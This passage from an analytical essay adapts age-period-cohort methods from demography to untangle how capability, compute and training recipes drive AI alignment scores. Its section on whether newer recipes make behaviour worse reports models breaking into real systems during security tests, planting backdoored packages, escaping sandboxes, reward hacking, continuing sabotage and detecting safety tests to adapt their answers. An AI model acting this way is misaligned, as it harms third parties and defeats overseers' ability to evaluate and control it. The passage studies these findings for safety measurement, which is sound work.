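Attacks also accumulate. If the retest includes jailbreaks discovered since 2023, the older models face more attacks developed against them. Suppose this lowers a model's score by 0.2 points a year. Then α is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and π is 0.5, so the models improved by less than the retest suggests and the test drifted by more. A fixed list of prompts avoids the problem, but it only measures resistance to old attacks. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, so a scenario that depends on events in 2025 may confuse a 2023 model for reasons unrelated to its alignment.

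Retesting corrects only for changes in the test. The remaining 0.5 a year still combines the effects of capability and recipes, along with any advantage newer models gain from recognising the test or having seen its questions in training. But much of the dispute about alignment trends is over whether the tests have changed, and retesting can settle that easily. Of all the constraints that demographers use, this one gains the most usefulness when applied to AI.

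The relation among capability, compute and vintage suggests another zero. Physical compute is a count of arithmetic operations, and it is hard to see how the operations could affect a model's behaviour except through what the model learned from them. If they act only through capability, βC is zero. The two identified sums in the running example then give

βE = 0.2

βV = 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

So a tenfold increase in effective compute raises the alignment score by 0.2, and each year of newer recipes raises it by 0.9, not counting the effect of the capability those recipes add. At fixed compute, capability accounts for a tenth of the yearly improvement.

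One attraction of this constraint is that βE doesn't depend on g, the rate at which recipes become more efficient. Published estimates of g differ by a factor of nine. βV does depend on g. With the two sums unchanged, it falls from 0.96 at the lowest estimate of g to 0.64 at the highest.

The weak point is the phrase "only through capability", because an index of benchmark scores or a figure for effective compute does not cover everything a model learns. A developer who spends extra compute on reinforcement learning gives the model more chances to find loopholes in its training tasks, and the model may pick up habits that no capability benchmark detects. If this makes βC equal to −0.1, then βE is 0.3 and βV is 0.85, which is a tolerable error.

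The conclusion that recipes matter more than capability holds until βC reaches −0.8. At that value, βE is 1.0 and βV is 0.5, so with compute fixed, capability and recipes each contribute 0.5 points a year. But physical compute would then have to do a lot of harm of its own.

Bends provide a partial check on this constraint too. If capability's effect includes κE² and compute has no effect of its own, the coefficient on CV must be 2g times the coefficient on C². A different ratio would show that compute, or its combination with the recipe, has an effect that capability doesn't explain. βC = 0 is a reasonable working assumption, provided the analyst also reports how the results change if βC is somewhat different from zero.

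### The point nearest zero

Some methods choose a point on the solution line without requiring a reason from the researcher. The best known is the intrinsic estimator, which Fu, Yang and Land developed in papers from 2000 onwards. It takes the point nearest to zero.

In a simplified version with only three slopes, this means making α² + π² + γ² as small as possible. For the vocabulary example, α = 3 − π and γ = −2 − π, so the quantity to minimise is

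(3 − π)² + π² + (−2 − π)²

The minimum is at π = 1/3, where the slopes are 8/3 for age, 1/3 for period and −7/3 for cohort, so α − π + γ = 0. In *Age–Period–Cohort Models and the Perpendicular Solution*, which uses Frost's data as its example, O'Brien (2015) writes that people have discovered and rediscovered the same constraint "in multiple guises".

The full intrinsic estimator measures distance using the coefficients of all the age, period and cohort groups, so its answer depends on how many groups there are. With three ages, three periods and no bends, the age, period and cohort slopes for vocabulary are about 4.1, −1.1 and −0.9. With five periods, they are about 4.3, −1.3 and −0.7. The period slope is negative in both cases but positive in the simplified version, although θ1 and θ2 are the same in all three.

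In a simulation by Fosse and Winship, the estimator returned the true slopes of −2, 4 and 1 when there were three periods. With 1,000 periods and the same true slopes, it returned about −0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. In another simulation, they changed only the curvature of the age effect, and the estimated age slope varied between −4.5 and 0.5.

In *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2016) obtained very different trends by coding the groups in different ways. Land and colleagues (2016) defended the estimator in *Playing With the Rules and Making Misleading Statements*. They replied that only one coding, in which each set of effects sums to zero, defines the intrinsic estimator, and that this coding has long been conventional for balanced tables. They also said that every method needs a constraint and that they had always stated theirs. In data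 on the mortality of American women, omitting the first or the last category made almost no difference to the estimates.

They also never recommended using the estimator blindly. They advised researchers to plot the data first, then check whether one or two of the variables describe the data well enough, and only then estimate all three effects. *Ageing and dementia*, a study of policy in England, adopted the estimator partly because Masters and colleagues had argued that it fails only in situations that are very unlikely in real data.

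This defence is partly fair, because a critic who changes the coding is, strictly, criticising a different estimator. But Land and colleagues agree that the constraint depends on the number of age and period groups even when the coding is fixed, and that alone is damaging. Their second step is also unsafe, because it relies on the kind of comparison that led to a cohort slope of 2 being discarded in Fosse and Winship's simulation. Nobody can say how often real data resemble the cases where the method fails without knowing the true slopes.

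Constraining two groups to be equal can give a different answer from the intrinsic estimator, even when the groups really are equal. Land and colleagues write that the answers will then be the same apart from sampling error, but a small example contradicts this. In a table of three ages and three periods, suppose the true slopes are 3 for age and −2 for cohort, and the period effects are 0, 0 and 1. Correctly constraining the first two periods to be equal recovers the slopes of 3 and −2, but the intrinsic estimator gives about 4.2 and −0.8.

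The deeper objection is that there is no reason for the truth to lie near zero. *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* (te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers need a theoretical justification for the constraint before they apply it, and Fosse and Winship know of no social, biological or cultural theory that supplies one. The estimator has been proven to have low sampling variance, and its average over many samples has been proven to equal its value in the whole population, but that value is still just the point nearest zero. Researchers continue to use it, and *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* describes its estimates as free of "arbitrary classical constraints".

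For AI models there is a further problem, which demographers never face because they measure age, period and cohort in the same unit. Capability, compute and vintage have no common unit, so the distance from zero depends on the choice of units. These are the points nearest zero in the running example, with the recipe effect converted back to a yearly figure:

| Unit of vintage | Capability βE | Compute βC | Recipe βV per year |
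|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Years | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.84 |
| Decades | 1.86 | −1.66 | 0.07 |

If the recipe effect is measured per month, it is a twelfth of its yearly value, so its square adds little to the distance. The estimator then attributes nearly all the improvement to recipes and splits the 0.2 equally between capability and compute. If the effect is measured per decade, it is a large number, so the estimator shrinks it and attributes the improvement to capability. Changing the unit of time can therefore change the conclusion about what drives alignment.

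Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the units but doesn't solve the problem, because the standard deviations depend on which models are in the sample. Adding a few old models would change the answer even if they fitted the existing pattern perfectly.

Ridge regression selects much the same solution. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, and analysts often use it when their variables are strongly correlated. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* (Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman, 2025) treats it as equivalent to the intrinsic estimator. Ridge regression can be sensible for benchmark capability and release date, which are only correlated, because enough data will outweigh the penalty. When the dependence is exact, the penalty alone determines the point on the line, however much data there is. Ridge regression should therefore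 not be used to divide credit among effective compute, physical compute and vintage.

### Hierarchical models and model families

A hierarchical model treats cohort effects, and usually period effects, as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. This pulls noisy estimates towards the average, which is useful when some groups are small. Yang and Land proposed it for age-period-cohort analysis in 2006. Bell and Jones (2017), in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*, report that parts of the social and medical sciences adopted it enthusiastically, while critics, including themselves, argued that it was an attempt to do the impossible.

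The hidden constraint is easiest to see when only the cohort effects are random. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) proves that the estimated cohort slope must then be zero. The fitting procedure minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the cohort effects. Some choice of v always removes a cohort slope by shifting it into age and period without changing any prediction. This lowers the penalty, so the best solution never has a cohort slope.

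In the vocabulary example, treating cohort effects as random gives slopes of 5 for age, −2 for period and 0 for cohort, and the researcher concludes that period effects are reducing everyone's vocabulary. Treating period effects as random instead gives slopes of 3, 0 and −2 from the same data, and the researcher concludes that period has no effect. The software gives no warning in either case.

Most applications make both period and cohort random. Fitting the model then means trading one penalty off against the other, which usually flattens the cohort trend because there are more cohorts than periods. The same slope produces larger effects at the ends when it runs over more groups. With ten ages, ten periods and nineteen cohorts, the squared effects from a slope of 1 add up to 82.5 for periods and 570 for cohorts. If the penalty is equally strong for both, a cohort slope is penalized about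 seven times as much. Fosse and Winship fitted the model to survey data on party affiliation, trust and vocabulary, and the cohort trend came out flat every time. This is a problem for a method meant to study social change, since Ryder thought that much of that change came from differences between cohorts.

The model can recover the cohort slope when the cohort effect is curved enough. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only cohort had an effect. When the effect was a straight line, the model wrongly assigned it to age and period in all 100 datasets. When they added enough curvature without changing the slope, the model correctly assigned the effect to cohort in all 100. They also applied six versions of the model to the reported happiness of 54,674 Americans. With random cohort effects, estimated happiness rose again at older ages. With fixed cohort effects, it followed an inverted U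 over life, and younger cohorts were less happy.

Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman tested an alternative, the random walk model, which penalises differences between neighbouring groups' effects instead of the effects themselves. Its error fell below a fixed threshold in 10 of 13 constructed cases, against 4 for each of the other two methods. When they drew slopes and bends independently at random, no method recovered the true slopes. The random walk model regained its advantage when they made steep straight lines rare, so its success depends on the assumption that effects with large slopes also have large bends. Steady growth in compute and improvement in recipes would violate that assumption, and recent AI progress has been unusually steady.

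The same mechanism affects random effects for model families, such as those Nakao and Takemoto used in their hospital-robot study. Families have no natural order, but some are newer than others. Suppose that every model in family A came out in 2024 and broke the rules 80 per cent of the time, and every model in family B came out in 2026 and broke them 60 per cent of the time. The 20-point gap could come from two years of progress or from differences between the developers. With an ordinary baseline for each family, the regression can't estimate the date effect, and the software reports a problem or drops a variable. With random baselines, it reports an improvement of 10 points a year and no difference between families, because the regression penalizes differences between families but not the date effect.

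Real families include models from several dates, so the dependence isn't exact, and comparisons within a family provide evidence about date. The weight given to these comparisons depends on the estimated variance between families, which Nakao and Takemoto put at zero. That estimate was bound to be poor because only four families had more than one member.

A safer approach is to give each family its own unpenalised baseline, so the date effect comes only from comparisons within families. Another is to keep the random baselines but add each family's average release date as a variable, which lets the slope within families differ from the slope between them. Both will usually give wider intervals. If the two slopes differ greatly, the single date coefficient in the original model was partly measuring who trained the models.

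## Bounds from assumptions about sign and shape

An analyst who can't defend an exact equation may still be able to defend a weaker claim, for example that the risk of cancer doesn't fall as people grow older. Such a claim leaves part of the solution line rather than one point, which gives a range for each slope. If the claim is true, the range contains the true slope. Econometricians call this partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski developed it from 1990 onwards. With more data, the analyst could estimate the ends of the range more precisely but could not narrow it to a single value. Fosse and Winship brought the method to age, period and cohort in their 2019 paper on bounds.

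### How a range for one slope fixes the others

In the vocabulary example, α + π = 3 and γ + π = −2, so

π = 3 − α

γ = α − 5

Suppose there is reason to think that the age slope lies between 0 and 2. Putting those two values into the equations gives a period slope between 1 and 3 and a cohort slope between −5 and −3. In general, if α lies between αmin and αmax, then

θ1 − αmax ≤ π ≤ θ1 − αmin

(θ2 − θ1) + αmin ≤ γ ≤ (θ2 − θ1) + αmax

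An analyst can equally well start from a range for the period or cohort slope. All three ranges have the same width, because a step along the solution line changes each slope by the same amount. An analyst cannot choose a value from each range separately, because any one slope determines the other two. For example, an age slope of 2 requires a period slope of 1 and a cohort slope of −3.

Researchers are often willing to assume only the direction of an effect. If vocabulary doesn't decline with age, α is at least 0, so the period slope is at most 3 and the cohort slope is at least −5. The opposite assumption has stronger consequences because it fixes the signs of both slopes. If people lose words as they age, period effects must raise everyone's score by at least 3 points a year, and each cohort must start at least 5 points below the last.

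One sign leaves every range open at one end. Two signs sometimes close them:

| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and period not negative | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | −5 to −2 |
| Age not negative, cohort not positive | 0 to 5 | −2 to 3 | −5 to 0 |
| Age and cohort not negative | 5 or more | −2 or less | 0 or more |
| Period and cohort not negative | No solution | No solution | No solution |

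The ranges stay open at one end when one assumption is about the age slope, the other is about the cohort slope, and both have the same sign. These two slopes rise and fall together along the line, so both assumptions cut off the same end.

### Effects that never fall

Curvature can tighten the bound that comes from an assumption about direction. In the earlier example, the departures from a straight line at five successive ages were 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, so the departure falls by 3 between the first two ages. If vocabulary never falls with age, the straight line must rise by at least 3 a year to offset that drop. A slope of 3 is also enough for the other steps, which are −1, 1 and 3.

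The minimum slope is the size of the steepest fall between neighbouring departures, or zero if there is no fall. Here α is at least 3, so the period slope is at most 0 and the cohort slope is at least −2. The sign assumption alone would have allowed a period slope as high as 3. An analyst who set the effects of the first two ages equal would get the minimum as the only solution, while assuming "never falls" also allows any larger α.

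To set the other end of the range, the analyst might assume that the period effect rose at least once. Suppose the period departures in five yearly surveys are −1, 1, 0, 1 and −1. The steepest rise is 2, so the period effect would never rise if the period slope were −2 or lower. Excluding those slopes gives π > −2, which puts the age slope below 5 and the cohort slope below 0. Together, the two assumptions, neither of which uses a number other than zero, put the age slope between 3 and 5 and the period and cohort slopes both between −2 and 0.

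Assuming that an effect rises and then falls can be enough to bound its slope both above and below. Fosse and Winship analysed homicide arrests among American men from 1980 to 2012 and assumed that the age effect rises until ages 20 to 24 and falls afterwards. This assumption put the age slope between −2.885 and 0 and the period slope between −3.200 and −0.321. The cohort slope was between −1.453 and 1.427, so it could still have either sign.

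### The prostate cancer analysis

In their main example, Fosse and Winship used records from the National Cancer Institute's SEER programme of prostate cancer diagnoses among white and black men in nine areas of the United States from 1973 to 2013. They grouped men aged 40 to 89 into five-year age groups and the years into five-year periods, then took the logarithm of the number of diagnoses per 100,000 men for each combination of age group and period.

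The data gave θ1 = 7.344 and θ2 = 1.473. These can't be changes in the log rate per five-year group, because a slope of 7.344 would multiply a cohort's rate by more than 1,500 every five years. The safest reading uses only their signs and relative sizes.

They then assumed that diagnoses never fall with age between 40 and 85, since harmful exposures accumulate and cells become worse at repairing themselves. The age slope therefore had to be at least 8.104 to offset the steepest fall in the age departures. They also assumed that the period effect rose or held steady at some point, because screening improved over the years, so the period slope had to be at least −4.458.

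| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses never fall with age | 8.104 or more | −0.760 or less | 2.233 or more |
| Period effect does not fall throughout | 11.802 or less | −4.458 or more | 5.931 or less |
| Both, as reported | 8.110 to 11.800 | −4.456 to −0.766 | 2.239 to 5.929 |

The top two rows follow from the formulas. The reported ranges differ from those rows by a few thousandths, presumably because Fosse and Winship searched the line in small steps.

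After adding the curvature back, they concluded that the period effect stayed fairly flat until the early 1990s and then clearly fell. The cohort effect rose substantially, starting with men born in the 1920s. They suggest that fewer men in later cohorts died early of preventable diseases, so more lived long enough to develop a cancer of old age. They also warn that the analysis covers diagnoses, not deaths, and that the two can move in opposite directions when earlier detection leads to earlier treatment.

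Their argument for the period assumption is a little confused. They write that the PSA blood test, introduced in the 1980s, may have reduced apparent incidence by increasing detection. But more detection would ordinarily raise the number of diagnoses, which is what the assumption requires.

The conclusion that the cohort slope is positive is more secure than the conclusion that the period slope is negative. The period slope is negative only because the minimum age slope, 8.104, exceeds θ1, 7.344. If doctors test very old men less often, recorded diagnoses might fall slightly at the oldest ages even though the disease becomes more common. If allowing for this lowered the minimum by 0.8, the period slope could be zero or slightly positive. The cohort slope would remain positive unless the minimum dropped below 5.871.

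### When no solution satisfies the assumptions

In the vocabulary example, suppose we assume that neither the age effect nor the period effect ever falls. The age slope must then be at least 3 to offset the falls in the age departures. The steepest fall in the period departures is 2, so the period slope must be at least 2. The two slopes would then sum to at least 5, but the data fix their sum at 3. No point on the solution line satisfies both assumptions, so at least one is false. Assuming only that both slopes are positive would not have conflicted with the data, since two positive slopes can sum to 3.

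The contradiction doesn't reveal which assumption is wrong. A single sign assumption can never fail in this way, because each slope takes every possible value somewhere on the line. (Fosse and Winship's own illustration names the wrong pair. With θ1 = 1 and θ2 = −1, they reject the combination of age and cohort slopes that are both zero or negative, but slopes of −1, 2 and −3 fit. Their inequality actually rules out age and period slopes that are both zero or negative.)

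### Bounds on capability and recipes

In the running AI example, the data fix two sums:

βE + βC = 0.2

0.5βE + βV = 1.0

Suppose neither capability nor physical compute does harm, so βE and βC are both at least 0. Then neither can exceed 0.2. Since βV = 1.0 − 0.5βE, the recipe effect is between 0.9 and 1.0 a year. Newer recipes therefore account for at least nine tenths of the yearly improvement at fixed compute, not counting the capability they add.

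| Assumption | Capability βE | Compute βC | Recipe βV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability nor compute does harm | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Capability may do harm down to −0.5, compute does none | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.25 |
| Compute may do harm down to −0.5, capability does none | 0 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.65 to 1.0 |
| Neither capability nor newer recipes do harm, compute may do any amount | 0 to 2 | −1.8 to 0.2 | 0 to 1.0 |

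In the second row, βV can reach 1.25 because recipes may have had to offset harm from capability as well as produce the observed improvement. The bottom row is nearly useless because it allows recipes to explain anything from all of the improvement to none of it. So the assumption about compute matters most for the upper limit on capability. Assuming that newer recipes do no harm adds nothing to the top three rows, where βV is already well above zero.

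These ranges can be narrow enough to act on. In the earlier example of a rival developer that trains ten times more efficiently but copies nobody's behavioural work, the next model's score rises by 0 to 0.2 under the assumptions in the top row. Under those in the second row, it changes by between −0.5 and 0.2. That may be all a regulator needs to know, because under either set of assumptions the extra capability can't do much to make up for the missing work.

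The limits are only as accurate as the estimates of the two sums. If the estimate of 0.2 had a standard error of 0.15, its 95 per cent interval would reach about 0.5, and so would the upper limit for βE. Fosse and Winship recommend bootstrapping (repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data) because bounds that ignore sampling error are too narrow. The lower limit for βV also depends on g.

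### Whether newer recipes ever make behaviour worse

Leike's account of the early reasoning models, whose heavy reinforcement learning came with more deception and gaming of tests, already counts against the assumption that newer recipes never do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published more detailed evidence, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulation and ran eight released models through them. The table lists the models roughly in order of release, with the percentage of runs in which each one misbehaved:

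| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to break out of its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Severely harmful actions included planting a backdoored software package, faking an identity and breaking into a third party's system. A sandbox is the closed environment a model is supposed to stay in.

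Mythos 5 was newer and more capable than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic presumably used more compute to train it. If greater capability, more compute and newer recipes never raised the rate of severe harm, it could not have risen from 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 82 per cent for Mythos 5. At least one of these three assumptions is therefore wrong for this behaviour, unless the test result was misleading. The recipe is the most likely cause, because Mythos 5.1 was even more capable and its rate fell to 33 per cent.

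The simulation results match what happened on the live internet, where Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that UK AISI recorded across several models.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. It suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed exercises explains most of the differences in sandbox escapes, and it credits the later improvement partly to removing those exercises. One comparison supports this explanation. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained on exercises that encourage reward hacking attacked a simulated copy of the AI platform Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight released models did so. Training can therefore make behaviour worse without a large advance in capability.

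The claim that recipes improve behaviour on average is easier to defend. Anthropic also scored its models for biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The scores trended downward, with one large reversal at Mythos 5. Models from the Claude 4 series through Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, Mythos 5 averaged 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

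For severely harmful actions, though, even an average improvement is doubtful, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions against relying on the models' exact order because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. I would not be surprised if the sign of the recipe effect differed between kinds of misbehaviour. If it does, an analyst should assume a sign only for a broad score and over a year or more.

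### Whether capability ever does harm

The comparisons across released models gave mixed evidence on capability. In another set of tests, UK AISI measured how often models continued an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the four, did so 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The models also had different recipes, so capability may not explain the difference.

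Comparing one model at different points in its training holds the recipe roughly fixed. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 later, while the model was presumably also becoming more capable. This supports the view that capability and compute together do not make biased reasoning worse. But the training included exercises meant to improve alignment, and Anthropic found that adding more of them reduces biased reasoning, so the exercises may have caused the drop.

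A bigger worry is that more capable models are better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at telling when it was being tested, and that Mythos Preview seemed more aware than Opus 4.6. OpenAI has observed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Capability isn't the only cause, since Anthropic made Opus 4.5 less likely to suspect a test by removing a dataset.

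If recognition makes a model behave better in tests, it makes "capability does no harm" easier to believe about the score and harder to believe about behaviour in ordinary use. Write the effect of capability on the score as

βE = b + r

where b is its effect on behaviour in ordinary use and r is the extra score that comes from recognising tests. Suppose βE lies between 0 and 0.2, as in the top row of the bounds, and r is 0.3. Then b lies between −0.3 and −0.1. Greater capability would be making behaviour worse while the score stayed level or rose.

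Recognition can also lower a score. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. A model better at spotting simulations might therefore look worse without being more dangerous. If r could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, b would lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and its sign would be unknown.

However, evaluators can't simply discount such cases. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

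More realistic tests would narrow the range for r. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Until more alignment scores come from tests like that, the no-harm assumption is reasonable for a score but too strong for behaviour outside tests.

A sign that held for past models may not hold for the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale.

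### Why a handful of releases adds little

The prostate cancer analysis had ten age groups, nine periods and four decades of records. An analyst of AI recipes may have eight vintages with one or two models each. The rule for the minimum slope works badly with so few models because it depends only on the steepest fall.

Suppose a developer settles one recipe a quarter for two years, and the true recipe effects lie on a straight line. If each estimated effect has a random error of about 0.1, the steepest apparent fall among the seven steps will average about 0.2. The rule then requires a slope of at least 0.2 a quarter, or 0.8 a year, which in the running example would limit βE to at most 0.4. If the true values were βE = 2 and βV = 0, the bounds would exclude them because of noise.

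Fosse and Winship acknowledge that some of the curvature may be noise and suggest smoothing it. With eight recipes, a smoothed curve would probably have little curvature, and the assumption about shape would add almost nothing to an assumption about sign alone.

Assuming that recipes never make behaviour worse is misleading when one of them does. Suppose a bad recipe's departure is 0.5 lower than its predecessor's. Under this assumption, βV must be at least 0.5 a quarter, or 2 a year, which forces βE down to −2 or less. The analyst would therefore conclude from a bad recipe that recipes improve behaviour very quickly and that capability does great harm. If the analyst also assumes that capability is harmless, no solution remains, which at least exposes the mistake.

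### Why a range is still better than a point

Fosse and Winship concede that their constraints are "not verifiable or falsifiable from the data at hand". Some combinations of constraints can be inconsistent with the data, as the examples above show, but a consistent combination may still be false. Support for it has to come from theory or other data.

The same is true of every method that gives a single answer, and those methods assume more. Setting βC to exactly 0 gives βE = 0.2 and βV = 0.9, with standard errors that reflect only sampling error. Assuming that neither capability nor compute does harm allows every solution from that one down to βE = 0. A reader who doubts the assumption can see which end of the range would move. For example, a reader who thinks βC could be as low as −0.5 can raise the upper limit for βE to 0.7 without repeating the analysis.

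The data do not make the midpoint of a range any likelier than its ends, so treating it as the best guess is a misreading. This applies to the midpoints of Fosse and Winship's prostate cancer ranges, which they draw as dashed lines at 9.955 for age, −2.611 for period and 4.084 for cohort.

They also suggest replacing the hard limits with a prior distribution, which gives some slopes more weight than others before the analyst sees the data. This suits an assumption like "capability probably does little harm", where a cut-off at −0.5 would be artificial. But the data can't change the relative weights of points on the solution line, so these remain the ones the analyst chose.

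## Measuring or varying what the dates stand for

Constraints and bounds both require an assumption, because the dates alone don't determine a point on the solution line. But the dates only stand in for causes. An analyst who measures those causes has new data, and one who can change them can run an experiment. An AI developer can do this by training last year's recipe again with this year's compute, whereas a demographer can't raise the children of 1950 again under the conditions of 1990.

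### Unemployment in place of the year

In a 1977 study of women's employment, the sociologist George Farkas replaced period with the unemployment rate. Other researchers have replaced cohort with the cohort's size, its exposure to lead or its smoking habits. Fosse and Winship call these proxy variables. Farkas's substitution breaks the exact dependence among age, period and cohort because unemployment rises and falls from year to year, so adding a person's age to their birth year doesn't give the unemployment rate.

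In the vocabulary example, where θ1 = 3 and θ2 = −2, suppose the period affects scores only through how much the country reads. Average weekly reading falls unevenly, by a mean of 0.2 hours a year, and each weekly hour adds 10 points to the score. A regression of scores on age, birth year and average reading can estimate the 10-point effect because reading falls sharply in some years and hardly at all in others. The period slope is then −0.2 × 10 = −2, which makes the age slope 5 and the cohort slope 0.

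This works only if reading is the only route from period to vocabulary. Fosse and Winship suggest checking whether period still has any bends once the proxy is in the model, but that check can't detect a cause with a steady effect. Suppose television, which nobody measured, has also been adding a point a year, so that the true slopes are 4 for age, −1 for period and −1 for cohort. The regression still returns 5, −2 and 0. One point per calendar year is the same as one point per year of age plus one per birth year, so the age and cohort slopes absorb the effect of television and leave no bend in period for the check to detect.

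The method fails if the proxy changes linearly with time. If reading time had fallen by exactly 0.2 hours every year, it would be the calendar year in different units, and the original problem would remain. Fosse and Winship mention this in a footnote, but it is the main difficulty for AI.

### Why one variable's pathways are enough

Most causes are tied to more than one of age, period and cohort. Whether a man goes to church, for instance, may depend on both his age and the period. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008) handles such causes with a method borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

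In Pearl's example, an unmeasured genetic factor may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer, so simply comparing smokers with non-smokers could mislead. But suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. An analyst can then estimate b, the amount of tar that smoking leaves, and c, how much each unit of tar raises the risk among people who smoke equally. The effect of smoking is bc, which the analyst can calculate without measuring the genetic factor.

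If an analyst has measured every pathway from period to the outcome, period itself no longer needs to be in the equation. Age and cohort can both go in directly, since they vary separately, and the analyst doesn't have to know how either one affects the outcome. The pathways give the effect of period, and the regression gives the effects of age and cohort. Winship and Harding's main result is that measuring all the pathways of any one of the three variables identifies the total effects of all three, as long as the pathways aren't straight-line functions of the dates.

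### Political alienation, 1956 to 1980

They tried the method on 1,705 married white men aged 29 to 56, whom the National Election Surveys had interviewed in six presidential election years. The outcome was whether a man agreed that public officials don't care much what people like him think.

Their first model had one pathway each for period (employment), age (church attendance) and cohort (education). It ruled out so many other effects that it could be tested against the data, and it fit poorly. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the data, was 229.60 on 65 degrees of freedom, while a correct model would average about 65.

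The second model added the Watergate scandal, the president's party, the unemployment rate and the size of each cohort, and it let some causes act through others. Its chi-square was 62.84 on 62 degrees of freedom, and a correct model would fit worse than that 45 per cent of the time. In this model, moving from 1960 to 1976 raised alienation by 0.894, on a scale where the unexplained differences among men have a standard deviation of 1. Watergate contributed 0.494 of that and the president's party 0.358. Age had little effect, and men born in 1936 to 1939 were 0.157 less alienated than men born in 1908 to 1911, almost entirely because they had more education.

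Winship and Harding then applied older methods to the same men:

| Method | Period | Cohort | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.89 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| First model | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Leave out cohort | 0.84 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Leave out period | 0 | 1.09 | −0.27 |
| Set two ages equal | 1.25 | −0.59 | 0.48 |
| Set two cohorts equal | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

"One can get whatever result one wants by choosing the appropriate model!" they wrote. They prefer the second model because it passed a test that could have rejected it.

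That is an advantage over an untested constraint, but no test of fit can detect unmeasured causes that only shift the three slopes along the solution line. Since the equation for alienation contains none of the three dates, the test can in principle detect any other leftover trend. To go undetected, three unmeasured trends would have to balance exactly, the sort of coincidence that Voas and Chaves thought implausible in their study of religion.

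A more serious problem is that Winship and Harding mistakenly count only 1956 and 1960 as years with a Republican president. Gerald Ford, a Republican, was president in 1976. So a change of party can't explain any of the difference between 1960 and 1976, and the 0.358 must come from something else that separated the Eisenhower years from later ones.

Compared with 1964 and 1968, the party variable as coded puts alienation 0.358 lower in 1956 and 1960, and the Watergate variable puts it 0.494 higher in 1976 and 1980. Between the midpoints of these pairs of years, the rise is 0.045 a year and then 0.041 a year, which is almost a straight line. Any steadily growing cause of distrust would have produced much the same pattern. The model passed its test of fit because the test checks only whether the variables reproduce the pattern, and a mislabelled variable can do that.

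The approach can also give ranges. Winship and Harding assumed that cohort has no effect on church attendance. If it does, nobody can divide the 0.056 that passes through church attendance among the three dates. But if all three contributions have the same sign, the period effect still lies between 0.845 and 0.902. In *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach*, Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) explain that the full method requires a complete set of pathways for one variable and the right equation for each.

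### Measuring a recipe

The counterpart for AI is to measure the recipe itself and stop relying on its date. In the running example, the data fix βE + βC = 0.2 for a tenfold increase in compute and gβE + βV = 1.0 for a year of vintage, with g = 0.5. Let B be the amount of training aimed at behaviour, for example the number of exercises that teach a model to admit when it hasn't finished a task. If newer recipes affect behaviour only through B and through capability, then

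S = μ + (βE + βC)C + gβE·V + cB + error

where c is the effect of one more unit of B. The coefficient on vintage now contains only the effect of capability. If it falls from 1.0 to 0.1 when B enters the regression, βE is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and βC is 0.

As with television, an unmeasured steady cause would make these estimates wrong. If some other part of the recipe adds 0.2 a year, the coefficient on vintage is 0.3, and the analyst concludes that βE is 0.6 and βC is −0.4. B also has to change unevenly over time. If a developer adds the same number of exercises every quarter, B rises in a straight line with the date, and its effect can't be separated from the date's.

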